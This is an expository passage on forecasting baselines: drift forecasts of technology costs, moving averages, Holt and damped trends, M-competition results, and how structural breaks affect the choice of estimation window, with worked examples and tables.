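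Farmer and Lafond began with 66 yearly series on chemicals, energy, computer hardware, consumer goods, food and DNA sequencing. They tested each full series statistically and kept the 53 technologies whose costs had clearly fallen. The average yearly fall ranged from 1 or 2 percent for some goods to 0.84 in the logarithm of cost for DNA sequencing. The 13 excluded series included crude oil, petrol and nuclear electricity. For every possible starting year, they computed the drift from the last five yearly changes and forecast every later year in the record up to 20 years ahead, producing 6,391 forecasts.

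Technologies differ greatly in how erratic their costs are, so an error of 0.3 may be small for transistors and enormous for milk. To pool the errors, Farmer and Lafond divided each one by $\hat K$, the standard deviation of the five changes used to make the forecast. If the random-walk model is right, the expected square of this normalised error is

$$\frac{m-1}{m-3}\left(h + \frac{h^2}{m}\right)$$

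The first term in the brackets, $h$, comes from future shocks. Each year adds one shock, and their variances add up. This term would remain even if the forecaster knew the true drift. The second term comes from error in the estimated drift. An average of $m$ independent changes has variance $K^2/m$, and forecasting $h$ years ahead multiplies the error in the drift by $h$ and its variance by $h^2$. The fraction in front of the brackets allows for $\hat K$ being an estimate too. With five changes it equals 2, because a $\hat K$ calculated from so few changes is sometimes much too small, and dividing by it inflates the ratio.

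| Years ahead | Future shocks | Error in the drift, $m = 5$ | Error in the drift, $m = 16$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 6.3 |
| 20 | 20 | 80 | 25 |

The entries are in units of $K^2$. The two sources of error are equal when the horizon is as long as the window. At longer horizons, error in the estimated slope is the larger source. With a five-year window and a 20-year horizon, it accounts for four fifths of the expected squared error.

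The real errors grew with the horizon in the way the formula predicts, but they were about twice as large. Farmer and Lafond attributed the excess to autocorrelation, meaning that a year of unusually fast improvement tends to precede another one. Their revised model lets part of each shock carry over into the following year:

$$y_t - y_{t-1} = \mu + v_t + \theta v_{t-1}$$

Some carry-over is to be expected because many of the figures are yearly averages, and averaging a random walk within each year makes the changes between years correlated. The expression in brackets, $h + h^2/m$, then becomes

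$$\frac{-2\theta + \left(1 + \frac{2(m-1)\theta}{m} + \theta^2\right)\left(h + \frac{h^2}{m}\right)}{1+\theta^2}$$

With $\theta = 0.63$ and five changes, this raises the expected squared error 20 years ahead by about 70 percent. The approximation is poor for so short a window, so Farmer and Lafond simulated thousands of data sets with the same lengths as the real ones and ran the same forecasts on them. With $\theta = 0.63$, the simulated errors matched the real errors well from one year ahead to twenty. The correction widens the range of likely outcomes but does not change the forecast. Using the autocorrelation to adjust the forecast reduced the error by only a few percent, even one year ahead.

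The value of $\theta$ is the least certain part of the result. Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 because it reproduced the forecast errors. A weighted average of direct estimates from the individual series gave 0.25, which their tests rejected. They attributed the difference to short series and a model that is probably too simple. Changes in the underlying growth rate would also enlarge the errors, so the higher figure may partly reflect those changes. The model has no structural breaks, but the data do, so the backtest errors include their effects. Farmer and Lafond concluded that breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasting impossible.

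The test that excluded 13 technologies used the complete records, including years that the backtests treated as unknown. A forecaster at the time could not have known which declines in cost would fail to last, so the results probably make trend extrapolation look somewhat more accurate than it would have been in real use. Even among the remaining technologies, costs tended to end up slightly above forecasts made more than 11 years ahead, which is the error expected when improvement slows.

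### How much history the drift forecast should use

Farmer and Lafond first used a window of five changes so that short series could supply many forecasts, then tried other window lengths, $m$. The errors fell steadily as $m$ rose and were lowest at 16 changes, the longest window in their main comparison. The pattern held when they extended the window to 35, though only five technologies had enough data by then. Part of the fall comes from the error measure, because the fraction $(m-1)/(m-3)$ drops from 3 to 1.15 between $m = 4$ and $m = 16$ even if the forecasts get no better. More tellingly, the errors fell about as fast as a model with a constant growth rate predicts.

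A rough calculation shows how steady growth must have been. Adding the squared acceleration bias to the two terms above gives an expected squared error of

$$K^2\left(h + \frac{h^2}{m}\right) + \frac{c^2h^2(h+m)^2}{4}$$

and the best window satisfies

$$m^2(m+h) = \frac{2K^2}{c^2}$$

This rule is almost the same as the one for a trailing average on a trending series, except that noise in the growth rate replaces noise in the level. For a window of 16 or more to be best five years ahead, $c$ can be at most about 2 percent of $K$. Photovoltaic (solar) modules had a $K$ of 0.15, so a window that long would be best only if their log growth rate changed by no more than about 0.003 a year. If it changed by 0.02 a year, the best window would be three or four.

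Faster-improving technologies were less predictable. Across the 53 series, the standard deviation of the shocks was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. A technology whose log cost falls by 0.5 a year would have a typical shock of 0.40, enough to move its cost by half in a single year. Forecasters can use this relationship to roughly estimate the noise in a fast-moving series whose own record is too short to measure it.

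The range of likely solar module prices is wide even with a long record. From 33 yearly changes up to 2013, Farmer and Lafond estimated a drift of –0.10 a year. The median forecast for 2030 is therefore $e^{-1.7}$, or 18 percent of the 2013 price. The 95 percent range runs from about 2 percent to about 140 percent, and they put the chance of a price above the 2013 level at roughly 5 percent. They forecast the median because the mean also depends on the variance, which is harder to estimate.

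Part of that forecast can now be checked. From a 2013 price of $0.82 a watt, the drift gives a median of about $0.30 for 2023. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) reports a typical module cost of $0.26 a watt for that year. That figure is in 2020 dollars rather than 2013 dollars, so the real fall was somewhat larger than the two figures suggest. The reported cost was below the median but well inside the predicted range.

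François Lafond's review *Forecasting technological progress* (2025) brings together a decade of this research at Oxford's Institute for New Economic Thinking. It covers time-series models for performance curves, which trace a technology's cost or performance as it develops, as well as experience curves and the spread of technologies. An experience curve relates cost to cumulative production instead of time, and cost typically falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Experience curves may help forecasters anticipate a change in growth, since cost should fall more slowly when production slows.

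Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2018) applied a similar test to 51 products and technologies in *How Well Do Experience Curves Predict Technological Progress?*. They again estimated the parameters from five yearly changes in most of their tests, and they gave the experience curve the actual future production figures, which a real forecaster would not have. The results were often similar to those from assuming an exponential fall in cost. Baumgärtner and Farmer explain that the two rules give nearly the same forecast because, in the data studied so far, production has grown and costs have fallen roughly exponentially. The forecasts will diverge once production growth slows, and past data cannot yet show which rule will then be better.

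### Double averages and Holt's method

The drift forecast carries all of the latest value's noise forward, so other methods smooth the level as well as the slope. The eight months of orders are enough to show how these methods work.

Brown's double moving average, named after the operations researcher Robert G. Brown, uses the lag to correct itself. On a straight line, an $N$-period average trails the latest value by $b(N-1)/2$. An average of the last $N$ such averages trails the first average by the same amount again. The gap between the two is therefore an estimate of the lag, and the procedure is:

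1. Compute the trailing average at each date. With $N = 3$, the last three averages of the orders series are 31, 34 and 37, so $M' = 37$.
2. Average those averages: $M'' = (31 + 34 + 37)/3 = 34$.
3. Add the gap to the first average to get the current level: $2M' - M'' = 40$.
4. Convert the gap into a slope: $2(M' - M'')/(N-1) = 3$.
5. Forecast $40 + 3h$, which is 43 for month nine.

The correction removes the lag by giving old observations negative weights. In this example, the level estimate weights the five most recent months, starting with the latest, by 5/9, 4/9, 3/9, –2/9 and –1/9. The negative weights also make the forecast noisier. If the observations have independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the noise variance of the one-month forecast is $0.33\sigma^2$ with a plain three-month average and $1.27\sigma^2$ with the correction. With this window, the correction reduces the expected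 squared error only if the series rises by more than about $0.48\sigma$ a month. With a 12-month window, the threshold is about $0.06\sigma$, because the lag is longer and the slope estimate is more precise.

Holt's method does for exponential smoothing what the double average does for the trailing average. It keeps a level $L$ and a slope $B$, and updates each with its own weight:

$$L_t = \alpha y_t + (1-\alpha)(L_{t-1} + B_{t-1})$$

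$$B_t = \gamma(L_t - L_{t-1}) + (1-\gamma)B_{t-1}$$

The forecast for $h$ months ahead is $L_T + hB_T$, the level plus $h$ times the slope. In this example, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.4$, and the calculation starts in month two with a level of 24 and a slope of 4, the first change in the data. The forecast for month three is 28, but orders were 25, an error of –3. Adding half of the error to the forecast gives a new level of 26.5. Adding $\alpha\gamma = 0.2$ times the error to the slope gives a new slope of 3.4. By month eight the level is 39.6 and the slope is 2.69, so the forecast for month nine is 42.3.

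Holt's method has no lasting lag on a straight line, but it lags when growth accelerates. If the slope rises by $c$ each period, the estimated slope rises at the same rate only when the one-step error $e$ satisfies $\alpha\gamma e = c$, so the error settles at $c/(\alpha\gamma)$. With $\alpha\gamma = 0.2$, the error is $5c$, the same as for a drift forecast with a window of nine.

The damped trend, which Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, developed from Holt's method, assumes that growth will fade. It multiplies the slope by a number $\phi$, usually between 0 and 1, at every step:

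$$L_t = \alpha y_t + (1-\alpha)(L_{t-1} + \phi B_{t-1})$$

$$B_t = \gamma(L_t - L_{t-1}) + (1-\gamma)\phi B_{t-1}$$

$$\hat y_{T+h} = L_T + (\phi + \phi^2 + \dots + \phi^h)B_T$$

When $\phi$ is 1 this is Holt's method, and when $\phi$ is 0 it is simple exponential smoothing with a flat forecast. Between these values, the forecast rises by less each period and approaches a ceiling of $L_T + B_T\phi/(1-\phi)$. With $\phi = 0.9$ and the same weights and starting values, the orders series ends with a level of 39.0 and a slope of 2.28, so the forecast can never exceed 59.5.

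| Forecast of orders | Month 9 | Month 12 | Month 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trailing average, $N = 3$ | 37.0 | 37.0 | 37.0 |
| Drift, $m = 7$ | 41.7 | 49.9 | 71.6 |
| Double moving average, $N = 3$ | 43.0 | 52.0 | 76.0 |
| Holt | 42.3 | 50.4 | 71.9 |
| Damped trend, $\phi = 0.9$ | 41.0 | 46.0 | 53.7 |

The four methods with a slope give forecasts within 2 orders of each other for month nine. By month 20, the damped forecast is about 18 orders below the drift and Holt forecasts, although all of them fit the past reasonably well. That far ahead, the assumption about whether growth will last matters more than the method of measuring it.

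### Damped and undamped trends in forecasting competitions

The M competitions, organised by the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis and colleagues, compare methods by how well they forecast the withheld final values of large collections of series. The first used 1,001 series, mostly of company sales, industry sales and economic statistics. Linear trends frequently overshot the data at long horizons, which led Gardner and McKenzie to test damping on the same collection. They measured the mean absolute percentage error, which is the average absolute error as a percentage of the actual value.

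| Periods ahead | Damped trend | Holt, undamped | Holt as first run in the competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3% | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| 4 | 13.0% | 14.1% | 15.2% |
| 6 | 17.9% | 19.7% | 21.6% |
| 12 | 16.7% | 19.9% | 23.9% |
| 18 | 21.7% | 24.8% | 48.3% |
| All horizons | 16.2% | 18.1% | 22.9% |

The errors rise unevenly because the mix of series changes. Yearly series end at six periods and quarterly ones at eight, so only monthly series remain after the eighth.

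Damping reduced the average error by about a tenth, and by more at long horizons. The starting values had a larger effect. The original competition had run Holt's method backwards through the data to find an initial level and slope, which often produced negative initial forecasts and distorted the fit. Gardner and McKenzie instead started from a line fitted to the data, and this alone cut the average error from 22.9 to 18.1 percent.

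Damping the trend reduced the median error less than the mean error. The median was 8.4 percent with damping and 8.8 percent without it, and at four and six periods ahead the undamped trend had a slightly lower median. Most of the benefit therefore came from avoiding very large errors in a minority of series. The percentage measure also favours low forecasts, because on a positive series a forecast between zero and the actual value can be wrong by at most 100 percent, while the error of a forecast that is too high has no upper limit.

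In a subset of 111 series, damping the trend helped more with quarterly and monthly data than with yearly data. Most of the yearly series had strong trends. The fitting procedure set $\phi$ below 1 for only about a fifth of them, and accuracy was about the same as with Holt's method. The quarterly and monthly series had more erratic trends, and the procedure damped more than 70 percent of them and improved the forecasts. A commercial system by Rudolf Lewandowski, which damped the trend in every series, had among the best median errors in the competition but made some extremely large errors. Its forecasts fell well below series that kept growing strongly.

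Later work kept the damped trend as a standard method. Gardner's review *Exponential smoothing* concluded that it was still difficult to beat a damped trend applied to every series. *Why the damped trend works* suggests that the method does well because fitting it amounts to choosing automatically among simpler methods, from a random walk to a fixed trend. In the data from the third competition (Makridakis and Hibon, 2000, *The M3-Competition*), the fitted parameters produced a damped trend only about 43 percent of the time, so the method's good record comes partly from series where it reduced to a simpler method.

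### Damping and sustained exponential growth

If a trend continues, a damped forecast with a fixed $\phi$ below 1 lags behind it again. With the weights used for the orders series and $\phi = 0.9$, the forecast of a straight line eventually settles 0.43 periods of growth too low one step ahead and 6.6 periods too low twelve steps ahead. Holt's method and the drift forecast would both be exactly right on that line. If the line is the logarithm of a quantity that doubles every four months, the damped forecast is 64 percent of the actual value six months ahead, 32 percent twelve months ahead and 5 percent twenty-four months ahead.

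In principle the fitting procedure should prevent this by setting $\phi$ close to 1 for a steady trend. But Gardner and McKenzie, like most users, chose the parameters that minimized the squared errors one step ahead, where damping makes little difference. If the trend rises by a tenth of the noise's standard deviation each period, damping at 0.9 adds only about 0.2 percent of the noise variance to the expected squared error one step ahead. An effect this small can't be detected in a short record, so the fitted value of $\phi$, and with it most of the long-range forecast, may depend on noise.

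Damping the trend in the raw values of an exponential series is worse still, because even an undamped linear trend adds the same amount each period, while the series grows by a larger amount each time. For the quantity that doubles every four months, a forecast that repeats last month's absolute gain for a year reaches only 36 percent of the actual value. Gardner and McKenzie's equations allow a $\phi$ above 1, which makes the trend grow exponentially, but they considered this probably dangerous in an automatic system. Taking logarithms first and setting $\phi$ to 1 gives constant percentage growth.

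Some exponential declines slow over time, and the components of a series may show why. Baumgärtner and Farmer split the cost of renewable electricity into parts. The cost of solar modules and the remaining costs of building a solar plant have both fallen by about 12 percent a year since 1990. Wind turbines have become about 4 percent cheaper each year, but the other construction costs of wind farms have not fallen. As turbines get cheaper, these constant costs make up more of the total, so the forecast cost of wind power falls toward a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour and reaches about $43 in 2050. Solar falls to about $8 in the same forecast, or to $12–15 if its cost depends on cumulative production and deployment slows.

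Suppose half of a cost falls by 4 percent a year and the other half is constant. The total falls by 2 percent in the first year, and a drift forecast based on that rate predicts 60 percent of the original cost after 25 years. The actual figure is 68 percent. A damped trend in the logarithm of the cost has roughly the right shape here because it also approaches a floor, but a forecaster who looks at the components can explain the floor and estimate its level. Applying the same damping to solar costs would have assumed a slowdown that has not appeared in either of their main components.

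The amount of electricity generated has a firmer limit than its cost. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that, at current exponential rates, wind and solar would supply all useful energy by about 2036, so their growth must slow before then. Even so, energy forecasts have systematically underestimated the technologies most important for replacing fossil fuels, as Wagenvoort (2026) notes in *A brief exploration of S-curves*. An S-curve starts out almost exponential and then levels off, and it is hard to tell from the early part where it will level off. Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, use such curves to forecast solar output in 2050. Their median is about 85 petawatt-hours a year, with a 90 percent range of 18 to 290.

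## What happens after a break, and how much old data to keep

On a steady trend, old observations go out of date gradually. After a structural break, a lasting change in the process behind a series, they all become misleading at once. The simplest kind is a level shift, in which a series jumps by some amount $\delta$ and then fluctuates around the new level. Suppose a shop sells about 50 units a month until a competitor closes, and about 62 afterwards. After $k$ months at the new level, a trailing average over $N$ months contains $k$ new values and $N-k$ old ones, so on average its forecast misses by

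$$\delta\left(1-\frac{k}{N}\right)$$

At every horizon, the moving average's error falls in equal steps and reaches zero at $k=N$, when the last old value leaves the window. Exponential smoothing leaves an error of $\delta(1-\alpha)^k$, which shrinks quickly at first and then slowly. An average of the whole history, with $n$ observations before the shift, still misses by $\delta n/(n+k)$. The table gives the errors for the shop, assuming no noise and two years of sales before the shift.

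| New months observed, $k$ | Last value | Trailing average, $N=4$ | Exponential smoothing, $\alpha=0.4$ | Whole history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1 | 0 | 9 | 7.2 | 11.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 6 | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 2.6 | 10.7 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 | 10.3 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 9.0 |

After the break, the trailing average's errors add up to 30 units, or $\delta(N+1)/2$, where $\delta$ is the size of the break and $N$ is the number of months averaged. Exponential smoothing with the matching weight has the same total error, but it corrects more of the error early, so the sum of its squared errors is a sixth smaller. The average of the whole history takes 24 new months to halve its error.

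Simulations by Li, Lyu and Wang (2026), in *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting*, closely match the formula. The mean of their 2,000-value series jumps from 1 to 2 halfway through. Over the 1,500 forecasts they scored, the formula implies an average bias of 0.084 for a window of 250, 0.167 for 500 and 0.250 for 750. The simulated figures were 0.085, 0.168 and 0.251.

### Changes in growth

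A growth change gives the series a new slope, as happened to AI benchmark scores in 2024. Let the log growth rate change from $g_1$ to $g_2$. A drift forecast based on the last $m$ changes then averages $k$ new rates with $m-k$ old ones, and multiplies the error in that average by the horizon:

$$h\,(g_2-g_1)\left(1-\frac{k}{m}\right)$$

Suppose growth rises from 0.10 to 0.20 a year and the forecaster uses a five-year window to forecast five years ahead. The last column shows a fall from 0.20 to 0.10 instead.

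| New years observed, $k$ | Size of the error in the logarithm | Forecast as a share of the actual value, growth speeds up | Growth slows down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 61% | 165% |
| 1 | 0.40 | 67% | 149% |
| 2 | 0.30 | 74% | 135% |
| 3 | 0.20 | 82% | 122% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 90% | 111% |
| 5 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The forecaster discovers these errors late. A five-year forecast that comes due one year after the break was made four years before the break, so it misses only one year of the new growth and is off by 0.10. The recorded errors then climb to 0.50 in the fifth year and take another five years to return to zero. A sudden break therefore looks like a slow deterioration, and the recorded errors peak just when the current forecasts have recovered. One-year forecasts give an earlier warning because they miss by 0.10 in the first year and the forecaster knows it at once.

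A drift forecast does poorly after a level shift because it extrapolates the jump as growth. When the shop's sales rise from 50 to 62, a drift forecast with $m=4$ starts from the correct new level but adds 3 units a month, so its ten-month-ahead forecast is 30 units too high until the jump leaves the window. With $m=1$, the forecast would be 120 units too high, but only for one month. Shortening the window therefore helps after a growth change and hurts after a level shift, and the forecaster cannot tell from the first unusual observation which of the two has happened.

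### Why no baseline foresees a break

Every baseline computes its forecast from past values alone, so a coming break doesn't change the forecast. A level shift then adds $\delta$ to every method's error, and the methods differ only in how fast they recover.

Sprangers, Challu and colleagues (2026), in *SynForecast*, measured this directly. They generated 300 artificial monthly series of 144 values, and then the same series again with one level shift at a chosen date. The shift was three times the typical standard deviation of the series, and the two versions matched exactly until it occurred. Three methods forecast the last 18 months of both versions:

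- The seasonal naive method repeats the value from the same month a year earlier.
- AutoETS automatically selects a form of exponential smoothing and fits it to the whole history.
- NHITS is a small neural network that takes only the latest 18 values as input.

The table shows how much the shift increased each method's MASE, averaged over five repetitions.

| Date of the shift | Seasonal naive | AutoETS | NHITS |
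|---|---|---|---|
| 72 months before the forecast | 0.00 | +0.07 | +0.01 |
| 36 months before | 0.00 | +0.07 | +0.01 |
| 18 months before | 0.00 | +0.08 | +0.33 |
| 6 months before | +1.14 | +0.15 | +1.39 |
| 1 month before | +1.62 | +1.44 | +1.90 |
| 6 months into the forecast | +1.14 | +1.28 | +1.33 |
| *MASE without a shift* | *1.01* | *0.81* | *0.72* |

The error that the shift adds to the seasonal naive forecasts depends on how many of them have the wrong level. With one month observed after the shift, 17 of the 18 forecasts repeat a value from the old level. With six months observed, 12 do, and the added error falls almost exactly in proportion. When the shift comes six months into the forecast period, 12 forecasts again have the wrong level, and the added error is again 1.14.

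NHITS was the most accurate method when the series did not shift. Six months after a shift, its error was more than twice that of AutoETS, which had already adjusted to most of the change. Because AutoETS used the whole history, the shift still slightly increased its error even six years later. The shift was large and easy to see, and the methods would differ less after a smaller one. Sprangers and colleagues work for Nixtla, which develops the software they used to generate the series. They did not test a trailing average, but by the formula, a 12-month average would still miss by half the shift after six months.

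### When old data still help

After a break, the obvious remedy is to discard everything that came before it. But a mean of only a few new values is noisy, and slightly wrong old data can reduce the noise by more than they add in bias. Suppose the forecaster has $n_1$ observations from before a level shift and $n_2$ from after it, all with independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The mean of the new values alone is unbiased, with variance $\sigma^2/n_2$. The mean of all the values has a smaller variance, but it is off by the share of old data times the shift. Pooling gives the smaller expected squared error when

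$$\delta^2\left(\frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2}\right)^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n_1+n_2}<\frac{\sigma^2}{n_2}$$

Moving the second term to the right and simplifying leaves

$$|\delta|<\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}}$$

The right-hand side is the standard error of the difference between the old and new means, which is the typical size of the gap that noise alone would produce. Pooling is therefore better when the true shift is smaller than this standard error.

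Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 10, and there are 20 observations from before the break and 5 from after it. Pooling them then estimates the new level better than the new values alone if the shift is smaller than the threshold of 5. The new values alone have an expected squared error of 100/5 = 20, whatever the size of the shift. If the level has shifted by 3, pooling has a bias of 3 × 20/25 = 2.4 and a variance of 100/25 = 4, so its expected squared error is 2.4² + 4 ≈ 9.8, about half as much. If the shift is 8, the bias rises to 6.4 and the expected squared error to about 45, so the new values alone are better. When forecasting the next observation, that observation's noise adds 100 to each expected squared error.

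A forecast can use some of the old data without using all of it. With a shift of 8, adding just the latest old observation to the five new ones reduces the expected squared error from 20 to 18.4. Giving the old mean a weight of 22 percent reduces it to 15.5, the lowest possible for any weighting of the two means. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, prove a more general version of this result for regression models. The best share of old data is larger when the break is small, when there are few new observations, and when the noise increases at the break, since the old observations are then more precise than the new ones.

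These calculations require the true size of the shift, which the forecaster must estimate mostly from the same few new values. Pesaran and Timmermann tested a method that estimates the size and date of the break and then calculates how much old data to keep. In their simulations, its squared errors were generally slightly larger than those from using only the data after the estimated break.

### Testing for a break and cutting the window

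To cut the window, a forecaster has to find the date of the break. The standard procedure, developed by the econometricians Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron, tries every possible date and chooses the one that minimizes the sum of squared deviations from the means on either side. For the values 49, 52, 50, 61, 63 and 62, the sum is 114.5 with a break after the second value, 6.7 after the third and 90.5 after the fourth, so the procedure chooses the third. With several breaks, the number of possible combinations becomes very large, but $T$ observations contain only $T(T+1)/2$ possible segments. A computer can calculate the fit of each segment once and then search efficiently for the best combination.

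Some break date will fit best even in pure noise, so the forecaster also has to test whether the improvement in fit is larger than chance would produce. Searching over many dates makes a large improvement more likely to occur by chance, so the test needs a higher threshold than a test of a date fixed in advance.

The review *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (Casini and Perron, 2018) describes several weaknesses of methods for detecting and dating breaks. Every segment must have a minimum length, so the procedure cannot date a break until enough observations follow it. If successive errors are correlated, the method whose confidence sets for the break date have the most accurate coverage can produce a set that spans the entire sample, even when the break is very large. One common test can become less likely to find a shift as the shift grows, because it estimates the noise as if no break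 had occurred, and a large shift inflates that estimate.

In Pesaran and Timmermann's simulations with samples of 100 observations, errors in dating the break left old data in the window. After a small break at observation 25, two methods that relied on the estimated date used 87 observations on average, although only 75 came after the break. After a large break at observation 75, the average estimated date was 62, so the window included about 13 old observations and the 25 new ones. Cutting the window worked well for large breaks, but methods that did not try to find the date were more accurate for small ones.

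### Detection delay and false alarms

Distinguishing a shift from noise takes time. In the example with 20 old observations and a shift of 8, even if the forecaster knows when the break might have occurred, a test for a difference in means at the 5 percent level detects the shift 36 percent of the time after 5 new observations, about 54 percent after 10 and about 72 percent after 20. A five-period trailing average has fully adjusted to the shift after 5 new observations.

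A stricter test raises fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a shift. At the 1 percent level, the chance of finding the same shift after 5 observations drops to about 16 percent. Repeating a looser test produces many false alarms. Twelve independent checks at the 5 percent level have a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm. Monthly checks share most of their data, so the chance is somewhat lower, but over a year it is still far above 5 percent.

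A false alarm increases the expected error because the forecaster discards good data. If the level has not moved, cutting the window from 25 observations to 5 raises the expected squared error of the estimated level from 4 to 20. Missing a real shift of 8 raises that error from 20 to 45. The better threshold therefore depends on how often the series breaks and how large its breaks are, and a short record contains few breaks from which to estimate either.

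### Methods that do not need a break date

A forecaster can instead choose the window by past accuracy. Pesaran and Timmermann set aside the last quarter of the data, forecast each of those observations with every possible starting date for the window, and used the starting date with the smallest squared errors. This procedure, called cross-validation, responds to several small breaks as easily as to one large one, but evidence about the new regime is as scarce as in a formal test. A long window looks best if most of the scored forecasts come from before the break, and scoring only the latest few makes the ranking mostly noise.

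Averaging the forecasts from several windows avoids having to choose one. With windows of 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 observations, each of the latest five values appears in all five averages and gets a total weight of 9.1 percent. Each of the oldest five appears only in the longest average and gets 0.8 percent. Exponential smoothing is another option that needs no break date.

The table compares these methods for the same example, with 20 old observations, 5 new ones and a noise standard deviation of 10. The entries are expected squared errors of the estimated level. The testing row assumes the forecaster knows the possible break date and the noise level, which favours testing.

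| Method | No shift | Shift of 3 | Shift of 8 | Shift of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New observations only | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| All 25 observations | 4.0 | 9.8 | 45.0 | 260 |
| Test at 5 percent, cut if significant | 8.5 | 14.8 | 38.2 | 23.3 |
| Average over five windows | 6.2 | 8.8 | 25.1 | 124 |
| Exponential weights, $\alpha=0.05$ | 4.5 | 8.8 | 34.7 | 193 |
| Exponential weights, $\alpha=0.2$ | 11.2 | 12.1 | 18.0 | 53.5 |
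| Best weighting if the shift were known | 4.0 | 8.2 | 15.5 | 19.1 |

Testing for a break does well when there is no shift or the shift is obvious. It does badly when the shift is 8, which is large enough to matter but which the test usually misses. Averaging over windows does better than testing in every case except the largest shift, and it doesn't require estimating the date of the break. The results for exponential weights depend heavily on $\alpha$, and the better value depends on the size of the shift, which is unknown.

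Pesaran and Pick (2010), in *Forecast Combination across Estimation Windows*, reached similar conclusions for longer samples. They prove that when the longest window contains a break, averaging over windows always has a smaller bias than using that window alone. With 100 observations and no break, averaging windows one observation apart raised the expected squared forecast error by less than 1 percent of the noise variance. After a shift of one standard deviation, it lowered the error by between 19 and 39 percent of the noise variance. They also compared averaging with using the Bai–Perron procedure to cut the window, in 10,000 simulated samples with breaks 5, 10 or 20 observations before the end. Averaging was more accurate for shifts of up to three quarters of a standard deviation, and cutting the window was more accurate for a shift of a full standard deviation.

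Their test on real data mainly shows that discarding older data can make forecasts worse. For weekly returns on 20 stock index futures, averaging forecasts across windows gave an RMSE about 3 percent lower than using only the data after the last detected break. But the plain average of all past returns was nearly as accurate, and averaging across windows did not significantly beat it for any of the 20 series.

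### Differenced forecasts

The econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry recommend another kind of protection for models that pull forecasts back toward an estimated long-run mean. Suppose a series returns halfway to its mean each period:

$$y_t=\mu+\phi(y_{t-1}-\mu)+\varepsilon_t,\qquad \phi=0.5$$

If $\mu$ shifts from 50 to 62 and the forecaster keeps the old estimate, that estimate pulls each forecast toward the wrong level. Without noise, the series rises from 50 to 56, 59 and 60.5, while the forecasts for those three periods are 50, 53 and 54.5. The error is $(1-\phi)\delta = 6$ every period until the forecaster re-estimates the mean.

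Their "robust" version forecasts the change in the series instead of its level. Subtracting the equation for one period from the equation for the next removes $\mu$, which leaves the forecast

$$\hat y_{T+1}=y_T+\phi(y_T-y_{T-1})$$

The differenced forecast also misses by 6 when the shift occurs, but its next two forecasts, 59 and 60.5, are exactly right. However, the latest shock now enters the forecast in full, which doubles the one-step-ahead error variance from $\sigma^2$ to $2\sigma^2$. Differencing therefore only adds noise before a shift, but is worthwhile afterward when $(1-\phi)|\delta|$ is larger than $\sigma$.

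With $\phi=0$, the differenced forecast is the last value. A drift forecast with $m=1$ gives the equivalent protection against a change in growth, because it uses the new growth rate after one observation. This is risky at long horizons, since a temporary increase of 0.05 in the log growth rate would raise a forecast ten years ahead by 65 percent.

### An adaptive window for financial risk

Li and colleagues propose a method that uses tests to choose the window. At each date it uses the longest window whose estimate is consistent with the estimates from all shorter ones. For a forecast of the mean, it measures disagreement as the squared difference between the long-window and short-window means. To estimate how much disagreement is normal, it draws many random samples from the values in the short window and calculates the squared difference between each sample's mean and the short-window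 mean. The 90th percentile of these differences is the threshold. The method rejects a long window if its disagreement with any shorter window exceeds the threshold for that comparison.

In the simulation where the mean jumped from 1 to 2, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5. Over the 1,500 forecasts, the adaptive window had a total squared error of 17.9, compared with 85.6 for a fixed window of 250 and 502 for the whole history. An earlier adaptive method with a preset threshold did slightly better, at 14.8. When the noise changed along with the mean, the preset threshold no longer suited the data, and the earlier method's total error was 298, compared with 64 for the newer adaptive window.

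A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection. Moving the threshold from the 80th percentile to the 99th lengthened the average window from 263 to 547 observations and nearly doubled the bias. It also reduced the total squared error from 24.9 to 11.9, because a shift of two standard deviations is easy to detect and false alarms added more error than delay did. But the stricter threshold worsened forecasts of Value-at-Risk, here the loss that a portfolio should exceed only 5 percent of the time. Value-at-Risk depends on rare extreme values, so a shift takes longer to show up in the estimates.

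Li and colleagues then forecast extreme daily losses on the S&P 500 from the end of 2006 to October 2025. They jointly scored forecasts of Value-at-Risk and of the average loss on days when losses exceed it, with lower scores being better.

| Method | Whole period | 2008 financial crisis | COVID-19 | 2025 tariffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New adaptive window | 2.26 | 3.25 | 4.05 | 2.31 |
| Earlier adaptive method | 2.31 | 3.19 | 3.88 | 2.39 |
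| Fixed, 250 days | 2.36 | 3.66 | 4.18 | 2.39 |
| Fixed, 750 days | 2.42 | 4.04 | 4.22 | 2.30 |
| Whole history | 2.44 | 4.18 | 4.14 | 2.33 |

The adaptive window scored 4 percent better than the 250-day window over the whole period and 11 percent better during the financial crisis. The earlier method did even better in the crisis and the pandemic, but it was sensitive to its settings. Reducing one constant from 0.05 to 0.01 worsened its score for the whole period from 2.31 to 3.13, much worse than any fixed window's.

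Adaptive windows help less when a series changes gradually, because no single date separates good data from bad. In two of three simulations with a continuously moving mean, a fixed window of 250 observations gave slightly better Value-at-Risk forecasts than the new method. In *Forecasting under Long Memory and Nonstationarity*, Hassler and Pohle (2019) found that a medium-sized rolling window worked best for inflation and stock market volatility. They attribute this to a balance between estimation noise and gradual change.

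## Testing the baseline: inflation and stock returns

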